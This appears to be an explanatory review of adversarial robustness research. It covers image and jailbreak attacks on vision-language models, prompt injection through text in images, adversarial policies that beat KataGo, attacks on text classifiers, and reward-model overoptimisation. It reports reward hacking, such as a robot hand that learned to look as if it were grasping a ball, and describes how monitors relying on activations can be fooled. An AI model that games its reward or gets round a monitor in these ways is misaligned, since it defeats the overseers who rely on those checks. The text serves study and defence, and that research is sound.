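Perturbations made for one encoder often fool only closely related encoders. ImageBind and AudioCLIP were built from different versions of CLIP, a widely used image-text encoder. Zhang and colleagues attacked publicly available encoders of both designs with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Examples made on an encoder of the same design as the target fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 88%, compared with 0% and 1% for examples made on the other design. Examples made by attacking both designs at once fooled ImageBind 100% of the time and AudioCLIP 90%. But these tests used a partly trained AudioCLIP,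 and the attack did not transfer to the fully trained version.

Only 3% of the adversarial examples transferred directly to Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon whose workings are secret. Using them as starting points for a search that queried Titan repeatedly raised the success rate to 42% on 50 photographs, at a cost of about a dollar per image.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, had even less success with transfer. A vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model so that it can answer questions about pictures. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules. Here, it was an image optimised to make the model comply with harmful requests. With full access to a model, the attack always worked within 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language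 model had received safety training.

Yet across more than 40 open models, these images had almost no effect on any model except the one they were made for, even when the two models shared an image encoder or a language model. An image made to attack eight models together worked on all eight and took no more steps to find than an image for one model, but it was no more effective on other models.

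Transfer appeared only between near-copies. When two models started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data, the image used to attack one raised the other's score for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. The effect gradually faded with further training of the same model. Schaeffer and colleagues got strong transfer to most targets by attacking eight near-copies of a target at once, but not to one target whose training had an extra stage.

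Under the feature view, we would expect more transfer than this. These images behave more like Nakkiran's adversarial bugs. Vision-language models are still vulnerable to transfer, though. In 2023, other researchers built Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with perturbations of up to 16/255, by attacking several stand-in models. They used it against Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V, and it fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time.

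Attack-Bard also works on large models it was not made for. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) found that its perturbations cut the accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision-90B by more than half and that of Qwen-2.5-VL-72B by more than three quarters. These models have 90 billion and 72 billion parameters. The attacker's goal probably explains part of the difference from the jailbreak results. Attack-Bard succeeds with any wrong answer, while a jailbreak has to steer the model through a long and specific reply.

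### Instructions written in a picture

A picture can also contain readable instructions, such as on a sign or in a web banner. If a model obeys one of these instead of doing what its user asked, it has read the words correctly but mistaken part of the picture for an order. This is a different kind of mistake, called prompt injection. A better encoder would not fix it, and might even read the words more reliably. The red-light attack on PaliGemma 2 was not prompt injection, because it contained no words.

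An attacker can combine text in an image with small changes to its pixels. McDonald and colleagues wrote an insulting reply into a photograph, then used PGD with a budget of 16/255 to make models repeat it. They measured the attack's progress by the model's loss on that reply, where a higher loss means the attack is further from succeeding. Telling the model to ignore any text in the picture raised this loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for a model with extensive adversarial training. The same instruction did not help a model without adversarial training, and the attack succeeded within 300 steps. Apparently, a model must recognize what is in an image before it can follow instructions about it.

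### Programs that beat every human at Go

The board game Go is a good test of whether the weakness disappears once a system is far better than people at its task. KataGo, the strongest open Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search that looks ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early when KataGo played without search. A simple rule about passing completely stopped this attack, so they trained a second adversary against KataGo with the rule added.

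The second adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones and captures it. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

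The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo only because KataGo misjudges the ring of stones. For most of a lost game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

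The results against KataGo avoid some of the difficulties with adversarial images. The adversary may play any legal move, so there is no pixel budget to dispute. The rules determine the winner, so there is no question of whether the correct answer has changed. People can also see KataGo's mistake, which makes the weakness hard to attribute to patterns that humans cannot perceive.

### Three defences for Go programs

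In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses. KataGo's developer had already introduced the first, which was to start a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was at fault. The team then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

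| Defended program | New attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same program | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
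| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks used in training. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier adversaries when it searched enough. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the defender, beat it 81% of the time. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, for example with a different shape of stones inside it. Human players find these variations as easy to handle as the original, so the defended programs had evidently not learned how to counter this kind of attack in general.

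The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the defender searched with 4,096 visits, and training the adversary for longer did not seem to help. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

The transformer is vulnerable too, so the convolutional design can't be the cause. It even lost 2.5% of games to the original ring adversary, which had never played against it before. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its misjudgement of rings. They can't rule out a more general fault of deep learning.

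### What replaces the pixel budget in text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Changing a token is never invisible in the way that shifting a pixel value by 1/255 is, and replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Researchers therefore limit where and how much an attacker may write, and check separately that the correct answer stays the same.

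In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could add 10 or 25 tokens to the end of a text that a model had to classify. The added tokens could not change the correct label in two of the tasks, and Howe and colleagues inspected a sample by hand for the others. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), the attacker instead filled a marked passage that the model had been told to ignore.

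The closest equivalent of a pixel budget is a limit on the length of the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. An attacker with full access can optimise such vectors directly while staying within the limit. Ordinary users cannot enter vectors, so this attack is mainly useful for measuring the worst case.

Jailbreaks are harder to define. Whether a model should refuse a harmful request usually depends on a policy rather than a correct label, and people disagree about how the policy applies. A jailbreak also doesn't have to resemble any original text. When someone rewords a request until the model answers it, we may not be able to tell whether the model made a mistake or the new request is acceptable.

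### Model size and adversarial training

Howe and colleagues tested two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the absolute figures are out of date, but the range of sizes makes the trends useful. They fine-tuned the models to classify texts and counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly before the attack.

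Howe and colleagues found that size alone did not reliably make language models harder to attack. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, increasing the model from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters made the attack more successful, and on a task about word lengths, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more consistently under attack, but the models tested had received safety training, which the researchers consider the likely reason.

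Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall. They also better resisted an attacker who inserted the tokens slightly before the end of the text. No model reliably resisted the attack when the tokens were at the beginning.

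To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues calculated how much computation A an attacker needs for a success rate of 2%, given the amount D that the defender spent on adversarial training. The results roughly follow

A = k·Dˢ,

where s was below 1 for every model size in the comparison. If s were 0.5, say, the defender would have to quadruple D just to double the attacker's costs. For a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore gains when both sides double their spending. But k rose with model size. If that continued, attacks on a large enough model could eventually cost more than its defence. This is an extrapolation from one family of small models on spam detection, and it assumes that nobody finds a better attack.

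### More computation at answer time

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI had the company's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without adversarial training against the attacks. In one group of tests, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer. When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. The same happened in most tests in which a web page contained instructions meant to mislead the model.

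Some attacks asked the model for seven times the correct answer. A model that hardly reasoned could not work out what the attacker wanted, so longer reasoning at first raised the attacks' success rate, and lowered it only when the model reasoned longer still.

Longer reasoning brought little sign of improvement on requests for harmful information. An automated attacker that could reword the requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, since many of the reworded requests no longer clearly violated the model's policy. That is plausible, but it also means that longer reasoning does not solve a large part of the practical problem. Forty human testers attacking o1-preview, however, needed an average of 22.6 attempts per success at the highest level of reasoning, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 11.0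 at the lowest.

Longer reasoning can also create new weaknesses. Zaremba and colleagues found prompts that made o1-mini reason less, and so fail more often. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

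Reasoning helped much less against altered images. A version of o1 with vision got 46% of the Attack-Bard photographs wrong, and still got 39% wrong at the highest level of reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues reported. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning can't correct for a perturbation if the model's encoder has already represented the picture incorrectly. They compared immediate answers with answers given after step-by-step reasoning in FARE-LLaVA, whose encoder has light adversarial training, and Delta2-LLaVA, which had adversarial training at every stage.

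| Model | Unaltered: at once | Unaltered: reasoning | Altered: at once | Altered: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The two large models chose from 1,000 classes and the others from 30, so the table can't show whether size helps. On altered images, only the two models with adversarial training had a statistically reliable gain from reasoning. With 200 images, though, the difference between LLaVA's gain of 6.5 points and FARE-LLaVA's 9.5 could easily be due to chance.

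A white-box test by McDonald and colleagues gives clearer support. They used PGD to make models misreport an object's shape, colour or texture. As a crude substitute for reasoning, they put the correct description in the prompt up to five times and told the model to trust it over the picture. With a very large budget of 64/255, five repetitions raised the number of steps the attack needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2-LLaVA, compared with no description. Extra computation seems to amplify the robustness a model already has, so it helps little when a model has almost none.

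### Whether the cause is the same

There is fairly good evidence that image-text models are vulnerable for the same reason as ordinary classifiers. The same attack works at the same perturbation budgets, and adversarial training helps in the same way. When PGD made Delta2-LLaVA call a football a cube, the ball looked more cuboid, much as attacks on robust classifiers add features that people recognise. But these experiments don't show whether the attacks exploit useful non-robust features or bugs, and the uneven transfer suggests that both are present.

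KataGo's problem looks different. Wang and colleagues compared its activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring in one of them. The activations diverged mainly in a few channels of one late layer, and adversarial training had changed the same channels. KataGo's developer proposed that the network classifies a group as safe or unsafe by a local rule that fails for large groups. The transformer failed too, so such a rule would not be limited to convolutional networks. The rule would be a little like a non-robust feature, because it works in ordinary games but an opponent can exploit it. Unlike the faint textures in photographs, it stands in for a concept that amateurs learn easily.

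Attacks on language models probably succeed for several reasons. Adding optimised tokens to a text that a model has to classify resembles an attack on an image classifier. A reworded request works through its meaning instead, and may succeed because the rules are vague or two instructions conflict. No experiment discussed here traces either kind of failure to the mechanisms proposed for images.

Training against known attacks on Go, text and image models stopped those attacks but did not prevent new ones. This pattern does not require a common mechanism, because any system that learns from a limited range of situations will be wrong about some others, and an attacker can use an optimiser to search for those.

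## Whether learned concepts can be trusted under attack

High test accuracy is a reason to trust a model's learned concept, such as "cat" or "helpful answer", on natural inputs, but not under attack. When nobody chooses inputs for their effect on the model, the concept only has to match the human one on natural inputs. Under attack, a person or a process picks inputs because the model gives them a high score or a wrong label, and the concept has to match the human one on those inputs too.

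Suppose a model scores answers to questions and badly overrates one answer in 1,000. Someone who checks 100 random answers has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Someone else generates 10,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. About ten of these are overrated, and if they outscore all the others, the one kept will almost certainly be overrated, even though the model is equally accurate in both cases.

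Testing a model on more random inputs doesn't show that it can withstand an attack. If it makes no errors on 10,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 300 errors in a million inputs. An attacker with access to the model's gradients can often find an error within 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), without searching through a million inputs.

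### The pessimistic argument

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* considers an AI system that uses a learned function to judge whether an action is good. The function may be right almost always on natural inputs and still be unsafe as the guide for an enormous search. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A learned concept is a proxy. Training makes it agree with the intended concept on inputs like the training data, but not elsewhere.
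2. On some other inputs the two disagree, and the proxy gives some of these a very high score.
3. A strong enough search for high scores will find such inputs.
4. Strong optimisation against a learned concept will therefore produce bad results, however accurate the concept is on natural inputs.

The search in step 3 may be carried out by an attacker running PGD or by a training process. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that its outputs earn higher scores, so it will exploit a scoring mistake even if no one intends an attack.

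A commenter on the essay illustrates step 1 with a video game. Suppose random button presses beat the first boss less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ games. A million random games will almost certainly never beat the boss, so a model trained on them has no data about the rest of the game, which is where a search for high scores leads.

Step 2 is more open to dispute, because a classifier can in principle be right everywhere. In a 2018 exchange quoted in the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever a model learns. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and no feasible amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guessed that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes only a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that with enough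 of both, adversarial training would probably work.

The 2024 essay leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues made with robust networks also changed what people saw. Larger networks and more data have improved adversarial training. But the best CIFAR-10 network still fails on about a quarter of attacked images, and the scaling formula of Bartoldson and colleagues implies that reaching even 90% accuracy on them would take far more compute than is practical. Christiano may be right about what robustness requires, but current methods can't meet those requirements with a realistic amount of compute.

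Another commenter points out that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every attacked input. With photographs, researchers assume that a small change to the image doesn't change its correct label. We can't assume this for plans, because a small change may turn a good plan into a terrible one. Asking people to judge each altered plan would be slow, and they might judge some wrongly.

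### Optimising against a reward model

Language models offer a way to measure how quickly optimisation goes wrong. Developers often train them with a reward model, a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then optimise the language model to earn high scores from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tracked what happened to the true quality of the answers. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people:

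1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons.
4. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

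They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold score R follows

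R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy and method.

Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best result comes at d = 2, or about 150 candidate answers. By d = 4, or about 24 million candidates, the chosen answers are no better than random ones from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

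Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Single questions are less orderly than the averages, but they show what goes wrong. This is how the winning answer changed for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

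| Candidates | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy model scores three wrong answers above the right one. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. The experiment measures the gap between these two reward models, but not any additional gap between the gold model and what people want.

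### Why the true score falls

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In its mildest form, the proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise. If both are normally distributed around zero, the expected true score of an answer with proxy score s is

s · Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)).

If the true score and the noise have equal variances, on average half of any proxy score is real. Optimising the proxy then raises the true score by less than the proxy score, but further optimisation never lowers the true score. Noise of this kind therefore can't explain the fall in true score that Gao and colleagues observed.

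They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length itself, and optimisation will then keep lengthening answers after the extra length has stopped helping. This is the same failure as in step 1 of the pessimistic argument.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Penalising that distance had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues suspect this result depends on their settings.

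Some newer methods optimise a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model, but over-optimisation still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well when GPT-4, another language model, judges the quality of the answers. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

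These experiments support step 3, even though nobody set out to fool the reward model and the search never used its gradients. They also show that moderate optimisation against an imperfect proxy improves results. The argument's conclusion therefore applies only beyond a certain amount of optimisation, which increases as the proxy improves. Gao and colleagues caution that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

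### The optimistic argument

The pessimistic argument would be much weaker if capable learners tended to arrive at the same concepts as people. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect this. A gas contains a vast number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume summarise nearly everything about it that matters from a distance. The hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarised in this way, and that people and AI systems will both learn these summaries as concepts. A model would then share our concept of a tree because the concept reflects the structure of trees themselves, and labels would be needed only to attach the right word to it.

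*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are already converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its main measure takes an item, such as a photograph, lists the items closest to it in each of two networks' representations, and calculates the share that appear on both lists. A score of 1 means that the lists always match. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to one another. Using Wikipedia images and their captions, Huh and colleagues also found that better language models were more similar to vision models, even when the language models had learned only from text.

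They suggest three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world, for networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. The similarity that such a network assigns to two observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [ P(a given b)/P(a) ],

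where P(a given b) is the probability of meeting a close to b. If a normally turns up 10% of the time but 40% of the time near b, the similarity is log 4 ≈ 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for text, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions brought language and vision models closer together, but their similarity reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also accept that systems built for one narrow task may do well with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

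Later work disputes how much models' representations converge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) corrected similarity scores for the similarity expected by chance. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), this correction removed most of the growth in overall similarity with model size. Larger models still agreed more about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a real trend, so wider convergence remains possible.

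*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On the CKA measure of similarity, untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the similarity must come from their shared design. The trained models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Gröger and colleagues found CKA unreliable for comparing models of different sizes, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

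### Whether shared concepts would be safe

Even if networks converged completely, that wouldn't show that their concepts are safe under attack, because these studies measure similarity only on ordinary images and text. If networks converge on the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe, an attacker who has one network can use it to attack the others. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related philosophical objection that networks may be converging on spurious correlations rather than a model of reality.

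Two of the causes that Huh and colleagues propose are relevant here: training on many tasks and a preference for simple solutions. Training on many tasks might weaken fragile features, since a faint texture that separates dogs from cats may be useless for most other purposes. That would support the optimists, but the image-text encoders that Zhang and colleagues attacked learn from very varied captions, and a change of 1/255 per pixel value is still enough to mislead them. A preference for simple solutions may even make models easier to attack, since Sanyal and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to standard training's bias towards simple boundaries.

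Optimists also point to image generators. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites Katja Grace's observation that these easily produce realistic faces, although a programmer listing everything a face needs might leave out the nostrils. A commenter replies that we shouldn't expect adversarial problems there, because a generator only has to produce another example like its training data. The success of generators is therefore evidence that learned concepts work on natural inputs. Adversarial problems would be more likely if someone searched millions of generated pictures for the one that a classifier scores as most face-like.

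Agreement between networks and people on inputs chosen to make them disagree would be more relevant evidence for the optimists. Gaziv and colleagues found some evidence of such agreement, since attacks on robust networks often moved people towards the same wrong category. But people still withstood perturbations that fooled the networks, and Salvatore and colleagues found that robust networks often assign high confidence to noise.

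### Patterns that come from the instrument

Buckner argues that some fragile features may be artefacts, which carry information but come partly from the instrument that records or processes the data. Others in the debate often assume that these features are either real patterns or noise.

Buckner's main example is lens flare. A flare in a photograph indicates where a light source was and how bright, but its shape also depends on the lens, and the flare itself was not an object in the scene. Someone who knows how lenses produce flares can use one to locate the sun, but others may mistake it for an object. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees gave him visual migraines as he cycled. He had them nowhere else in the country, so they perfectly predicted that he was in the forest, even though they were not a feature of it.

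An image artefact such as lens flare is good evidence of its usual cause only while nothing else produces it. Anyone with editing software can add a flare to a photograph taken indoors, and a system that treats flares as proof of sunlight will misclassify the photograph as sunlit. But a system that takes account of how flares arise could check whether the shadows point away from the apparent light source.

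We can't discard every pattern that people fail to see, however, because some are real. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see markings on plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Buckner connects this to Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction". Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", which means green before some future date or blue after it. The observations fit both descriptions equally well, so we can't use them to decide which one to rely on. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that picks out useful properties such as green. Networks don't share that history, and Buckner suggests that some patterns they find might serve science better than the ones that seem natural to us.

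He proposes three ways to identify artefacts:

- **Trace their origin.** Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Engineers traced these to the step size of one operation and found ways to reduce them.
- **Compare different methods.** A pattern that many kinds of learning find is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. By this standard, the supervised and contrastive networks' separate sets of fragile patterns look suspicious, though a method may also miss a real pattern because its objective doesn't reward it.
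- **Intervene.** Treating the migraine changes nothing about the forest. But if changing a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably real.

Interventions are harder to interpret for photographs. Editing a picture of a dog doesn't change the dog itself, whether the edit is to the texture or to the ears. A better test would be to photograph the same dog with a different camera, because a pattern that disappears came from the first camera.

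### Explanations that leave out what matters

Ilyas and colleagues doubt that explaining the answers of a model trained in the standard way can show people whether it relies on fragile patterns. A faithful explanation has to mention every feature that matters to the answer. Some of these features mean nothing to people, so an explanation that people understand will leave them out. Many methods produce cleaner pictures of what a network responds to by favouring smooth or natural-looking ones, but they argue that this hides features the network uses. In their view, the remedy is to build human assumptions into training, as adversarial training does.

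The earlier example with two equally informative inputs shows how much it can matter when an explanation omits one. The standard classifier gives the inputs weights of 2 and 20, and a small change can reverse the second input. Suppose an explanation mentions only the first. On natural data, predictions from the first input alone match the classifier's answers at least 97% of the time, so the explanation looks nearly faithful. Under the attack with an L2 budget of 0.4, the first input barely changes and still predicts the right answer about 97% of the time, but the classifier is right only 49% of the time. An explanation, like the classifier itself, can therefore pass every check on natural inputs and fail under attack.

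The claim is stronger for explanations that consist of pictures for people to recognise than for explanations in words and measurements. We can't see ultraviolet light, but we can understand that a bee finds a flower by its ultraviolet markings. Similarly, if researchers could trace a fragile feature to the blur of a particular lens, an explanation that mentioned the blur could be both faithful and understandable. But nobody has such an explanation for most of the features that networks use.

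Interpretability methods can also be unstable. Heat maps that mark the important pixels often depend on gradients, and a standard network's gradients can change greatly while its answers stay the same. Methods that use a network's internal activations are vulnerable too. Engstrom and colleagues showed that a barely noticeable change to a picture can give a standard network nearly the same activations as a quite different picture. A monitor that relies on those activations would then describe the wrong picture. If the monitor is a trained network, an attacker may also be able to fool it directly.

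### When the danger is smaller in practice

Few real attackers have a model's weights, and many can alter only part of an input. These limits protect a private model well if it restricts queries and shares little with public models. They help much less when the weights are public or an attacker can get a close copy, since attacks transfer well between near-copies. They give a reward model no protection against a training process, which has to query it constantly. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the reward model's scores alone were enough for over-optimisation.

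Independent checks can help against both attackers and training processes. If each of two checks misses one attack in 20 and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in 400 will get past both. But checks that share features tend to fail together, as the networks in Goodfellow and colleagues' ensemble did. Joint failures would be more common if models converged on similar features. Checks of a different kind, such as a second sensor, a test of the outcome or a person with time to investigate, are more likely to fail separately.

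A check also has to stay outside the optimisation. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, the check becomes part of the target, and further adjustments will start to exploit its mistakes. Developers put much less pressure on the check if they measure true quality from time to time and stop when that quality is near its peak.

Another option is to collect new human judgements as the model changes and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculate that if k rounds of this share the total distance d equally, the true score becomes

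R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The peak then lies k times farther from the starting model and is k times higher. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, which can't hold for very many rounds. It also assumes that the new judgements are correct.

That last assumption can fail, because people make mistakes too. Some altered images do look like something else, and it would be unreasonable to reject a model for errors that a careful person would also make. Where a model replaces a human judge, the relevant comparison is how often each fails under the same attack. People still do far better on small perturbations of photographs.

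When a system is optimised to satisfy human judgement, human error makes the problem worse. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The reward model may have correctly predicted that the raters would approve, but the raters were wrong to think the hand was grasping the ball. A second camera angle or a sensor in the hand might have helped, but a more robust reward model would not have.
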